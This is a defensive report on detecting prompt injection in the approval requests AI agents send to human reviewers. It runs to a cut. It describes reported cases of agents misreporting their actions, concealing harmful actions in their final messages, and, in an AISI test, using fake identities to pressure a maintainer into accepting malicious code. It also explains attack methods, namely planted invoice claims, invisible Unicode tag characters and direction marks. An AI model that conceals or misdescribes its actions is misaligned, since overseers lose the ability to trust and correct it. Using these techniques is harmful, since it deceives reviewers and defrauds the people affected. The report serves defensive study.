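# Detecting prompt injection in the requests AI agents send to human reviewers

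## What a review request contains and how outside text gets into it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary software carries out the choice. People use agents to pay bills, answer email, edit files and write code. Because some of those actions cost money or are hard to undo, many agents ask a person before taking them. A review request is any message in which an agent asks a person, the reviewer, to approve an action, answer a question or accept finished work.

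Human review works only if the request fairly describes what will happen. An outsider can sometimes distort that description by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or an invoice, and the reviewer then approves something they would have refused. A detector is any automatic check that marks a text, an action or a request as probably affected in this way. Building or evaluating a detector requires knowing what a request contains and how an outsider's words reach it.

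### Agents, tool calls and the context window

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, then repeats this with that token added. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions such as opening a file, sending an email or making a payment. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which contains the tool's name and its arguments (the values to run it with). Software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

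The model's context window is the text it works from at any moment. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, the model's own earlier output and any text its tools have returned, all in one sequence.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by marking a value as data so that the database engine never runs it as a command, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this solution is not available for language models because they process both instructions and data as text from which they predict the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give some instructions priority or by labelling outside material, but the models still have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.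 David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions. *AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on defending agents, treats the agent's action as a function of the system instruction, the user's request and the context retrieved from outside. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tampers with the request. In indirect prompt injection, the user's request is harmless and the attacker tampers with the retrieved context.

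Indirect injection matters most for review requests, because the attacker and the reviewer are different people who may never have any contact. An attacker who is also the user would usually be approving their own request, though there are exceptions, such as when a customer asks a company's support agent for a refund that an employee must approve. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an indirect attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, only a way to place content in a web page, email, document, database record or reply from another program. The user sets off the attack by asking for that material, and *AgentSys* (2026) adds that one attacker can plant content in many pages or documents at once.

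How often this works depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to run 72 indirect injection scenarios, ten times each, on Claude models and a competitor's. Without an approval step, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so we can't infer from the low figure how often a determined attacker could succeed against the newer ones. An attack also counted as successful only if the agent took an irreversible harmful action, so the tests would not have counted an agent that sent a person a misleading request and then waited.

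Early attacks were often blunt orders to the model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. One email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 read like routine office correspondence and worked in half of the tests.

### The Northgate invoice

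Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare supplier payments. The agent opens an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier, Northgate Supplies. An outsider has added a note that Northgate's bank account has changed and that finance has already confirmed the new details. The agent then asks a clerk to approve "Pay Northgate Supplies $18,400, account updated per finance".

The recorded action is the exact tool call and its arguments, as captured by software the agent cannot alter. Here it is a payment to an account the company has never used, and nobody in finance has confirmed anything.

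The note can be just two false statements, with nothing that looks like a command. Fraudsters have long sent similar statements to accounts departments without any AI being involved. But when an agent passes on the invoice's claim about finance, the clerk sees what looks like information from the company's own system, rather than a claim made by whoever wrote the invoice.

### Kinds of review request

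The fullest account of how agents ask for approval is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* by Wang, Li and Tian (2026). They reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, and found that 15 of the 21 production systems pause during a task to get a person's approval. They worked from public documentation, and many of the systems are coding tools, so the survey is a better guide to how developers encounter these requests than to how an accounts clerk does.

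The most common review request is for approval of a single action. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks when it needs to leave the sandbox or use the network. Outside programming, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an agent in ChatGPT that pauses before completing a purchase, and advises users to check carefully that the action looks right, which is sensible advice if the screen shows the action.

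Other requests ask the reviewer to approve a whole plan before the agent carries it out. Claude Code lets the reviewer approve the plan and have the work proceed with few interruptions, approve it but review each edit, or send it back. The first option authorizes much more than the second. If the Northgate agent had proposed a plan to pay all the week's invoices, one approval could have covered the fraudulent payment without any mention of the bank account.

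Reviewers seem to treat plans differently from individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of those requests but reject 39% of plans. It suspects that many people approve the requests by reflex, though it also accepts that most are for safe, routine commands. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as a poor approach to the task.

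An agent can also ask a question or offer a choice. Anthropic's guide for developers separates these from permission requests, although both arrive through the same software channel. Questions are easy to overlook when designing checks because there may be no action yet to inspect. But if the agent asks "Should I use Northgate's updated account?" and the user says yes, that answer becomes an instruction, and the later payment will appear to follow it.

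Requests for information ask the person to supply something, such as an address or a login, that can cause harm if it reaches the wrong party. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting an agent to the program its user sees, lets an agent make these requests with a form or by opening a web page. Forms are for non-sensitive data only. The program must identify the agent that is asking, let the user edit the answers before sending them, and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. Before opening a web page, it must show which site the page belongs to and get the user's consent.

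Finally, an agent may hand over finished work. In programming, this is usually a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are merged into the main codebase. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines added and removed.

Review requests vary a lot in what they show. Some of the systems that Wang and colleagues examined ask little more than whether to allow the action. Others show the raw command, which a programmer can often judge but most other people can't, and a few add an explanation of the risk. The most detailed displays are diffs for file changes and written plans for approving a whole plan. For everyday approval of a single command, the reviewer typically sees one line of text.

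Some deployed systems now trust a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, though Wang and colleagues' survey reported that none did. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated approver the default in Claude Code, with a model doing the reviewer's job. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar option for Codex. When Anthropic's approver blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer route or ask the user to allow it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. A person therefore sees fewer requests, and some of them concern actions that an automatic check has already refused.

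### The parts of a request

Most review requests have some or all of four parts, and the outsider's influence differs from part to part. In the Northgate case they look like this.

| Part | What the clerk receives | Where it comes from | What the planted note can do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's explanation | "Pay Northgate Supplies $18,400, account updated per finance" | The model writes it | Supply false claims, which the model repeats or rewords |
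| Action and arguments | A payment with a payee, an amount and an account number | The model chooses the values; software records the call | Supply the account number |
| Attachments | The invoice | The outsider wrote or altered it | Mislead the clerk directly |
| Answer buttons | Approve or reject | The product's developers | Nothing, as long as the buttons are fixed |

The agent's explanation is free text in which it says what it wants to do and why. This is the easiest part of the request to read, but it deserves the least trust because the model writes it with the planted note in its context window.

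The recorded action is more reliable only in that it correctly shows which account will receive the money. It does not show that the account belongs to Northgate, and in this case the account number came directly from the outsider. A check that relies on the recorded action still needs something to compare it with.

The buttons on a review request determine the scope of the reviewer's answer. Many products offer an "always allow" option alongside one-time approval, and Wang and colleagues note that each use of it permanently expands what the agent may do without asking. Some products let the reviewer edit the arguments before approving, which would allow the clerk to restore the old account number. When the agent asks a multiple-choice question, the model may also write the choices, so an outsider who can influence the model can influence those choices.

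### From the invoice to the clerk and back

The whole path runs as follows.

1. The clerk asks the agent to prepare the week's payments. The agent calls a tool that opens the Northgate invoice, and software adds the text, including the planted note, to the context window.
2. The model continues from a sequence that now contains the company's instructions, the clerk's task and the outsider's note. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls the result an authority mismatch: the note affects the agent's behaviour although its author has no right to direct the agent.
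3. The model puts the new account number into the payment call. It also writes the explanation, where an unsupported claim on an invoice becomes "per finance".
4. Software holds the payment call, pauses the agent and shows the clerk the request.
5. The clerk approves. The payment goes ahead with the clerk's authority, and the company's log shows an employee's approval.

In step 3, the attack changes both the agent's action and its explanation, though an attack can change one without the other. The false explanation keeps the review from working. If the agent had used the new account but written "the invoice gives a new bank account, which I have not verified", the action would have been just as dangerous, but the clerk would have had a fair chance of stopping it.

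The last step makes the fraud harder to spot afterwards. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf, and David C describes language models as inherently confusable deputies. A review request can add a second deputy, the clerk, who has authority the agent lacks. The approval may also return to the context window as the user's own word, so the agent treats the new account as settled if another Northgate invoice arrives later in the same session.

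### Where a check can sit

There are four places on this path to put a check, and they differ mainly in what information is available there.

A check on the source can search the incoming invoice for hidden text or for orders addressed to an AI system. An ordinary sentence about a bank account provides much less evidence of an attack, since suppliers do change banks. OpenAI says more generally that recognising a well-developed attack at this stage means recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

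A check on the agent's behaviour tests whether the user's task explains what the agent does after reading the invoice, or whether the agent would have acted differently without the note. Wang and colleagues found five papers on checking actions against the user's request but no production system that did it, though Anthropic now says that its automated approver includes such a check. The Northgate payment is a difficult case for this approach because the clerk did ask the agent to pay Northgate, and only the account number is suspect.

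Once the request is finished, software can compare the explanation and the recorded action with each other and with the company's files. It could detect that this account is new by searching past payments, without interpreting the note. The same search would also flag every supplier that really has changed banks.

The remaining place is the reviewer's screen. Trusted rendering, which builds the screen from the recorded action instead of the agent's explanation, would show the clerk the account number whatever the agent had written. The screen could also mark the account as new and show that the claim about finance came from the invoice. The clerk can then ring finance and ask, which none of the automatic checks can do.

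## How a request can mislead the person who answers it

The clerk in the Northgate example will ring finance only if something makes them doubt the request. Misleading requests often give little reason for doubt because they look like the honest ones that arrive every day. Some contain a false statement, while others are entirely true but mislead through what they omit, how the screen displays them or what the agent did earlier.

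### Seven failures to check for

People commonly picture prompt injection as a command in a text, so the last column of this table shows whether the request still contains such a command when it reaches the reviewer.

| Failure | Harmless example | Does anything in the request read as an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| False description of the action | The agent asks to archive old newsletter drafts. The recorded action deletes them. | No |
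| True description with a material part left out | The agent asks to share the picnic sign-up sheet with the team. The link would also let anyone on the internet open it. | No |
| Planted claim that the agent repeats in good faith | A web page wrongly gives Monday as a museum's closing day. The agent repeats this and asks to move a visit to Tuesday. | No, only a statement of fact |
| Borrowed authority or urgency | The agent asks to order printer paper and adds that the office manager wants it done by noon. The manager has sent no such message. | Sometimes. A deadline can read as an instruction to the reviewer, but honest requests contain deadlines too |
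| Layout or characters that hide part of the text | The agent asks to delete a folder with a very long name. The approval box cuts off the end, so the reviewer can't tell it from the folder beside it. | Not in the visible text. The hidden part could contain one |
| Harmless last step that completes a forbidden sequence | Company rules keep the staff phone list internal. The agent has already copied it into a party-planning folder and now asks to invite an outside caterer to that folder. | No |
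| Sheer volume | The agent sends sixty requests to rename photos. One of the new names would overwrite an existing photo. | No |

The outsider's text may well have contained a command, but the request contains only what the agent wrote or did after reading that text. A detector that searches requests for commands would therefore miss most of the failures in the table, and it would also flag many ordinary deadlines.

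A false description is the easiest failure to define because the agent's explanation contradicts the recorded action. Omissions are harder to define because someone has to decide which facts are material. A workable test is whether the reviewer would have answered differently if they had known the missing fact. For example, an agent might ask to share a picnic sheet without mentioning that the link will be public. The omission matters if the sheet lists home phone numbers, but hardly matters if it lists only sandwich fillings.

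When an agent repeats a planted claim in good faith, its explanation matches both what it read and what it is about to do, so its behaviour may show no sign of dishonesty. The reviewer can find the error only by checking the claim against a source that whoever planted it doesn't control, such as a museum's own posted hours if the claim is about when it opens.

In the caterer example, each request would pass on its own. Only someone who knows about the earlier copy can see the problem, and the person who receives the invitation request may not be the one who approved the copying. A high volume of requests makes all of this worse, because reviewing sixty requests, even accurate ones, leaves less attention for the sixty-first.

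### How often people notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people working with agents that the researchers had deliberately compromised. They built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), with working email, documents and code, and recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 39% of the participants worked in IT or technical jobs, and 89% had a degree. Each person completed three of nine scenarios in a session of about 40 minutes.

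Five scenarios used indirect prompt injection:

- Hidden text in a job advert introduced an odd spelling into a cover letter.
- An invisible layer in a CV led a hiring agent to inflate the candidate's qualifications.
- A doctored questionnaire made a medical agent report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed.
- A comment in a job candidate's code distorted the agent's assessment of that code.
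- A web page led a research agent to stop searching and invent its citations.

Three more scenarios relied on the agent's memory. In the first, a planted developer guide led a coding agent to recommend a malicious software package. In the second, an email led a mail agent to send out personal information and then delete the evidence. In the third, a secretarial agent carried a user's health details from a medical appointment into a flight booking, with no outsider involved. For the ninth scenario, the researchers altered the description of a travel tool so that the agent added $10 to a rival taxi firm's fare.

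The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of trial runs. The study therefore measures what people do once the agent has been fooled, and it can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Most of the scenarios are also more like being asked to accept finished work than to approve a payment.

Li and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. Participants counted as identifying it only if they also correctly described how it worked. Among participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it, so roughly two thirds of those who sensed a problem could not explain it.

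Li and colleagues present both figures, 8.6% and 2.7%, as shares of participants, but their tables add up only if they are shares of completed tasks. The 183 people in the disclaimer group's results completed 549 tasks, of which 8.6% is 47 and 2.7% is 15. Across all groups, including those who saw stronger warnings, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, and the rate per task was 14.1%. The often-quoted 8.6% is therefore a fair guide to how many attacks people noticed, but it understates how many people noticed something at some point.

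For a reviewer, perceiving that something is wrong usually matters more than identifying the attack. A clerk who feels unsure and calls to check can stop a fraud without knowing what prompt injection is. However, part of the 8.6% perception figure may be false alarms, because every task in the experiment contained an attack. Without clean tasks for comparison, we can't tell how many participants would have called the output questionable anyway.

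Li and colleagues also argue that people recognise risky tasks but don't act more safely. Participants rated the depression questionnaire as the most serious scenario, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in the sample questionnaire that the researchers published, participants rate severity after being told about the manipulation. The rating may therefore not reflect what they thought while they were working.

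The participants' accounts of how they worked are more useful. One said he trusted the AI with the logic and checked only for simple syntax errors. A student checked the first few results and, once those matched, trusted the rest. A reviewer who does this with a large batch can miss a bad item later in it. Others were concentrating on the task and had no attention left for anything else.

### Expertise and scepticism

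Technical expertise did not help. In the disclaimer group, people with advanced IT or coding skills noticed attacks in 6.8% of tasks, against 9.6% for other participants. In the scenario with the malicious package, the experts never noticed the attack, while the others noticed it 8.1% of the time. When assessing a candidate's code, the experts noticed the attack in 9.1% of tasks and the others in 13.5%. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox", and suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the output but trust the process that produced it.

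That explanation is plausible, but the paradox is not well established. The overall gap, 14 of 207 tasks against 33 of 342, could easily be chance, and Li and colleagues report no significance test for it. According to an appendix, the researchers also gave the medical and programming scenarios to people with relevant backgrounds, although the main text describes the allocation as random, so the experts may have had harder tasks. A company would be unwise to assume that its engineers will spot these attacks, but it has no good reason to exclude them from reviewing requests.

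There is better evidence for scepticism. Li and colleagues describe a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent produces. Participants who reported relying on their own judgement perceived attacks in 19.6% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for all participants. Li and colleagues call this a 39.5% improvement, which is a relative figure. The difference is larger when the comparison is with only the remaining participants, whose rate works out at about 11%.

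People who perceived an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than those who didn't (3.68 out of 5, against 3.96), and more of them had seen AI systems go wrong before. But participants reported how they had judged the output only after seeing it, and a person who has just spotted something odd is more likely to say that they used their own judgement. Noticing the attack could therefore have led some participants to report more scepticism, which would make scepticism look more helpful than it was.

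Confident participants were no better at noticing attacks. About three quarters of the participants felt sure of their ability to spot problems with AI, but those with high confidence perceived attacks in 8.04% of tasks, compared with 8.89% for the less confident. Asking people how good they are at catching mistakes is therefore a poor way to choose reviewers.

### What warnings did

Li and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three warnings. The weakest was a disclaimer at the start, which only 24% of that group remembered seeing. Another was a small icon and reminder beside every reply from the agent. The strongest was a dialog that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious and required the participant to acknowledge the warning.

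| Warning | Attacks perceived (share of tasks) |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside each reply | 20.0% |
| Interrupting dialog | 25.0% |

Correct identification also rose, from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the dialog. But people given the dialog missed three quarters of the attacks, even though the experiment had no clean tasks and so no false alarms that could have led them to ignore it.

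The dialog helped most where checking was easy. Perception rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter, where a reader could see the odd spelling, and from 9.8% to 50% for the web research task. It rose less for the taxi fares, from 7.9% to 15%, and for the email task, from 9.3% to 15%. Finding the false fare would have required looking up the price independently. A warning may worry reviewers more without informing them if it gives them nothing to check it against.

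Warnings, whether the reminder or the dialog, also often led participants who missed the attack to trust the system more. Several explained that the alerts made them feel safer because they took the alerts as evidence of good built-in protection. In the dialog group, people who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant than those who caught it, by 4.59 to 3.96 out of 5.

The comparison between warnings calls for caution because the methods section puts 101, 103 and 99 people in the three groups, while the results give 183, 60 and 60. The ranking of the warnings makes sense and fits older research on computer security warnings, but the exact differences between them deserve little weight until the researchers explain the discrepancy.

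### Watching the agent work

A person can watch the agent throughout, rather than wait for a warning, and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with agents that use a graphical interface, clicking and typing on web pages as a person would. The pages contained dark patterns, designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Dark patterns let whoever controls a page influence an agent that visits it, but they are not prompt injection, since they need not contain any text meant for a language model.

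The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and recruited 22 people without telling them what the study was about. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which had performed best of six agents in an earlier phase. Participants watched a recording of it, with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task.

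Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. About eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person can change a percentage by about nine points.

Operator may also have caused much of the improvement. In the earlier phase, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five tasks are the closest thing in the study to a review request.

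| Dark pattern on which Operator stopped to ask | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings that assume consent | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that looks compulsory but isn't | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Relevant information made to look irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |

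Averaged over these tasks, people avoided the manipulation only about 54% of the time when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone.

Participants supervising an agent often stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided a manipulation they had never identified. But they also saw less of the page. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative 66% of the time after supervising, compared with 59% after working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one admitted not seeing the others at all.

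The display was partly to blame. Eight participants said they switched between the two panels and often missed actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons. One assumed it had picked the cheapest item. Participants almost always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked them to confirm it, but otherwise they tended to go along with whatever it did.

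### When the agent's message hides the attack

Supervisors in the Operator study could see every click, but many people see only the message an agent writes when it has finished, and an attacker can try to control that message too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition on this problem. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

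For an attack to count in most of the competition's scenarios, the agent had to take a specified harmful action and also write a final response that gave the user no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the response. In the other seven scenarios, the organisers checked only the action.

Two of the scenarios match failures in the table above. In one, a user asks an email assistant to look for urgent messages, and a successful attack makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary can then mislead the user even if every sentence in it is true. In the other, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the assistant posts a one-star review but reports that it posted five stars.

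The models all date from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding. The rate was 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, 1.3% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and the other eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, fell in between. These figures shouldn't be applied to current models. The Trajectory Labs tests, which used different scenarios, found a much lower rate for Anthropic's 2026 models.

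The competition also measured how often the agent's message concealed a successful attack. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its response passed the concealment test about 53% of the time, compared with 42% for Haiku 4.5, 37% for Sonnet 4.5 and 24% for Opus 4.5. In the remaining cases, the response usually contained some sign of trouble that an attentive user might have caught. Because concealment is common, it is worth checking what the agent reports against what it did.

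Success rates in a real deployment could be lower or higher than these. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked for the models' separate safety filters to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for attacks that get only a single turn. But the attackers couldn't adapt to the agent's replies over a longer conversation, as real attackers sometimes could.

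The competition also offered no reward for the attack that matters most for review requests, in which the agent asks for confirmation and the person says yes. In an example scoring guide that the organisers published, the attacker fails if the agent asks for confirmation before acting. That rule is reasonable if the aim is to make the agent act silently.

### Misleading explanations without an injection

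OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) lists this problem as its ninth entry, ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". More than 100 experts and practitioners helped to write the list, which follows the format of the security organisation's better-known lists of the most serious risks in web software. In OWASP's summary, "confident, polished explanations" misled human operators into approving harmful actions.

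The summary presents this as something that has already happened, but it cites no real incident for ASI09. It does cite incidents for some of the other entries, such as an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. ASI09 is best treated as expert opinion about where the risk lies, while the experiments provide evidence on how people respond. The category is useful mainly because it describes the effect on the operator without specifying a cause. An explanation can mislead because an outsider planted a claim, the model made a mistake, or the agent was pursuing something nobody had asked for.

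A case of the last kind became public in August 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing several models' hacking abilities on a challenge with internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, to approve the code. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused.

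The conduct AISI reports was the agent's own, not the result of a prompt injection. The conditions were also unusual, because the testers had disabled standard safety classifiers, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*. But the cause made no difference to the maintainer, who saw a proposed change that other people appeared to support. Text planted by an outsider could give a request the same borrowed authority. A detector that searched the agent's inputs for planted text would have found nothing. Checking the code, or whether the supporters were real, could have exposed the problem whatever its cause.

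The attempt failed because one person looked carefully. Mitchell reports that the case led security specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

### Would trained reviewers do better?

Neither experiment tested people whose job is to review agents' requests. HAT-Lab's participants were online volunteers, and the tutorial encouraged them to focus on finishing their tasks. An accounts clerk who knows the suppliers, has a checklist and must answer for a wrong payment should do better than 8.6%. The clerk can also ring finance, whereas a participant in an experiment has only the materials the researchers supplied.

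Other differences suggest that working reviewers may be easier to mislead than the study's participants. Every task in HAT-Lab contained an attack and each person did only three, so participants had little time to get bored. A working reviewer may handle hundreds of honest requests for every bad one, and people grow used to approval screens that never turn out to matter. Attackers can also study a particular company and tailor an attack to its routines, while Li and colleagues used the same attacks on everyone.

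The experiments also did not measure the unsafe approval rate, which a company needs to know. This is the share of requests that people should refuse but approve. HAT-Lab recorded whether people noticed something odd, but a reviewer can refuse a request without noticing an attack, as many of Operator's supervisors did, or feel uneasy and approve it anyway.

There is little evidence on whether training helps. Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab like a flight simulator, where people can encounter attacks safely and learn from them. Among participants who had seen the reminder or the dialog and perceived an attack, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. But this figure excludes people who did not notice an attack, and the researchers did not retest participants later to see whether their behaviour had changed.

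The IT professionals were the closest to trained reviewers in either study, and they did no better than anyone else. But their training was in technology, not in checking an agent's requests. Li and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for experts in medicine, hiring or finance. The open-source maintainer is a better example of an experienced reviewer doing the actual job, but one refusal can't establish a success rate, and a malicious change that a maintainer accepted without suspicion might never have been discovered.

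The differences between conditions probably carry over to trained reviewers better than the percentages do. Training seems unlikely to remove the advantage of a fact that takes seconds to check over one that takes an hour, or to help reviewers notice something the screen doesn't show. Managers can learn how many bad requests their team approves only by testing the team with requests whose faults they already know.

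## Screening the text for hidden characters and embedded instructions

Software can screen the source, such as the Northgate invoice, for an attack before the agent reads it, or screen the finished review request before the clerk reads it. The methods range from fixed rules about characters, which take almost no computation, to language models that read and classify the text. All of them depend on the attack leaving some evidence in the text.

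### Fixed rules

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. Some characters with different numbers look the same on screen, and others don't show at all, so a person and a model can get different messages from the same text. Simple rules can find many of these characters without interpreting the text.

| Rule | What it finds | Harmless text that also triggers it |
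|---|---|---|
| Normalise Unicode (convert variants of a character to one standard form) | Words in unusual variants of ordinary letters | Formulas, where x² can turn into x2 |
| Find look-alike letters | A Cyrillic letter inside an English name | Units such as μm, which mix Greek and Latin letters |
| Find invisible characters | Text that a model can read and a person can't see | Many emoji, and ordinary Persian spelling |
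| Find direction-changing characters | Text whose order on screen differs from its stored order | Arabic or Hebrew that contains English names or numbers |
| Strip active markup | Hidden page elements, and links that lead somewhere other than their wording suggests | Newsletters, and picture descriptions for blind readers |
| Cap the length | Text long enough to bury something | Contracts and long email threads |

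Normalisation lets later checks search for one version of a word instead of dozens. It does not change a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters, so finding look-alikes requires a separate list of easily confused characters. If a payee's name were "Northgate" with one Cyrillic letter, the clerk would see the usual name, but the payment software might treat it as a new supplier.

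The clearest example of invisible characters is Unicode's tag characters, which duplicate the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) reports that virtually no font displays them, yet several leading models read them as normal text and follow instructions written in them. A rule that covers only tag characters is too narrow. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found that 130 left no visible trace. Invisibility can depend on the program and the surrounding text, so developers need to test which characters are invisible on their own approval screen.

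Direction-changing characters matter most when the reviewer is looking at code. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) cites research by Boucher and Anderson, who used these characters to plant vulnerabilities in source code that human readers would not see. A reviewer could approve a diff that looks harmless on screen but behaves differently when run.

Attackers can also hide text in web pages and emails by placing it off screen or in labels meant for screen readers. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) reports that cleaning the markup and normalising characters makes models less likely to follow planted instructions, although the cleaning can also remove material that the task needs. A length cap helps only if software rejects or splits any text that exceeds it. If software screens only the first part of a document but passes on all of it, an attacker can put the instruction at the end.

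The Northgate note passes all of these rules because it is two visible sentences in ordinary letters. The rules would catch it only if the outsider had tried to hide it from the clerk, and the outsider had no need to hide a plausible note about a bank account.

### Why a screen should flag what it finds

Software that finds hidden text should show it to the reviewer rather than quietly delete it, because the text is evidence of possible manipulation. A supplier, for example, has few honest reasons to put invisible sentences in an invoice. If the software removes them without telling the clerk, the clerk sees a clean-looking invoice and doesn't learn that its sender tried to manipulate the agent.

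Removing hidden characters can also mislead the reviewer. Two file names can differ by a single invisible character. If the screen drops that character but the recorded action keeps it, the reviewer reads the name of one file while approving the deletion of another. Removal can also join fragments into a phrase that an earlier check would have caught had it been whole, so software has to repeat its checks after every change.

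A better approach is to keep the original text and show a marker where the hidden characters are, with their number and type. The agent can still work from a cleaned copy as long as the reviewer learns what the software removed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out, however, that a reviewer may be unable to interpret an exposed instruction that the model understands.

Flagging hidden characters also does less damage than deleting them when the rule is wrong, which will happen often in some languages. Arabic and Hebrew writers use invisible direction marks to keep numbers and foreign names in the right order, and Persian uses an invisible character in the normal spelling of many words. A family emoji can be several emoji held together by invisible joiners, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. Deleting all of these characters would misspell Persian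 words and break the flags.

Developers can reduce these false alarms by allowing the characters only where they belong. For example, they can allow a joiner between two emoji but mark a long run of joiners in an English sentence. The safest rule for tag characters is to allow the exact sequences that produce a recognised flag and mark every other use.

### How a trained classifier works

Fixed rules can't cover every way of giving a model an order. A trained classifier instead learns from examples what planted instructions tend to look like.

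1. Developers collect texts and label each one as harmless or as containing an injection.
2. They train a small language model on these examples until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Given a new text, the model outputs a score between 0 and 1.
3. Software splits any long text into windows, because these models can read only a limited amount at once.
4. The classifier scores each window, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole text.
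5. Software flags the text if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2, one of the best-known examples, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta recommends running it on windows of 512 tokens. *RAISED* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the classifier scores each new tool result and software replaces any flagged result in full with a short notice. If the Northgate invoice were replaced this way, the agent would never see the new account number, but a false alarm on an honest invoice would also stop the payment.

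Splitting a document into windows also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless window with probability *f*, and errors in different windows are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless document of *n* windows with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A document of 20,000 tokens fills about 40 windows. At a false alarm rate of 1% per window, the classifier would flag about a third of such documents even if none contained an attack. Real errors aren't fully independent, but a low rate per window can still produce far too many false alarms on long documents such as contracts.

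Training examples strongly affect what a classifier can find. In an experiment in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), PIGuard, a classifier with 184 million parameters, had an F1 score of 0.52 on new attacks. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. After one pass through about 32,000 labelled examples of those attacks and harmless text, PIGuard's F1 rose to 0.94. The test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

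### What current classifiers catch

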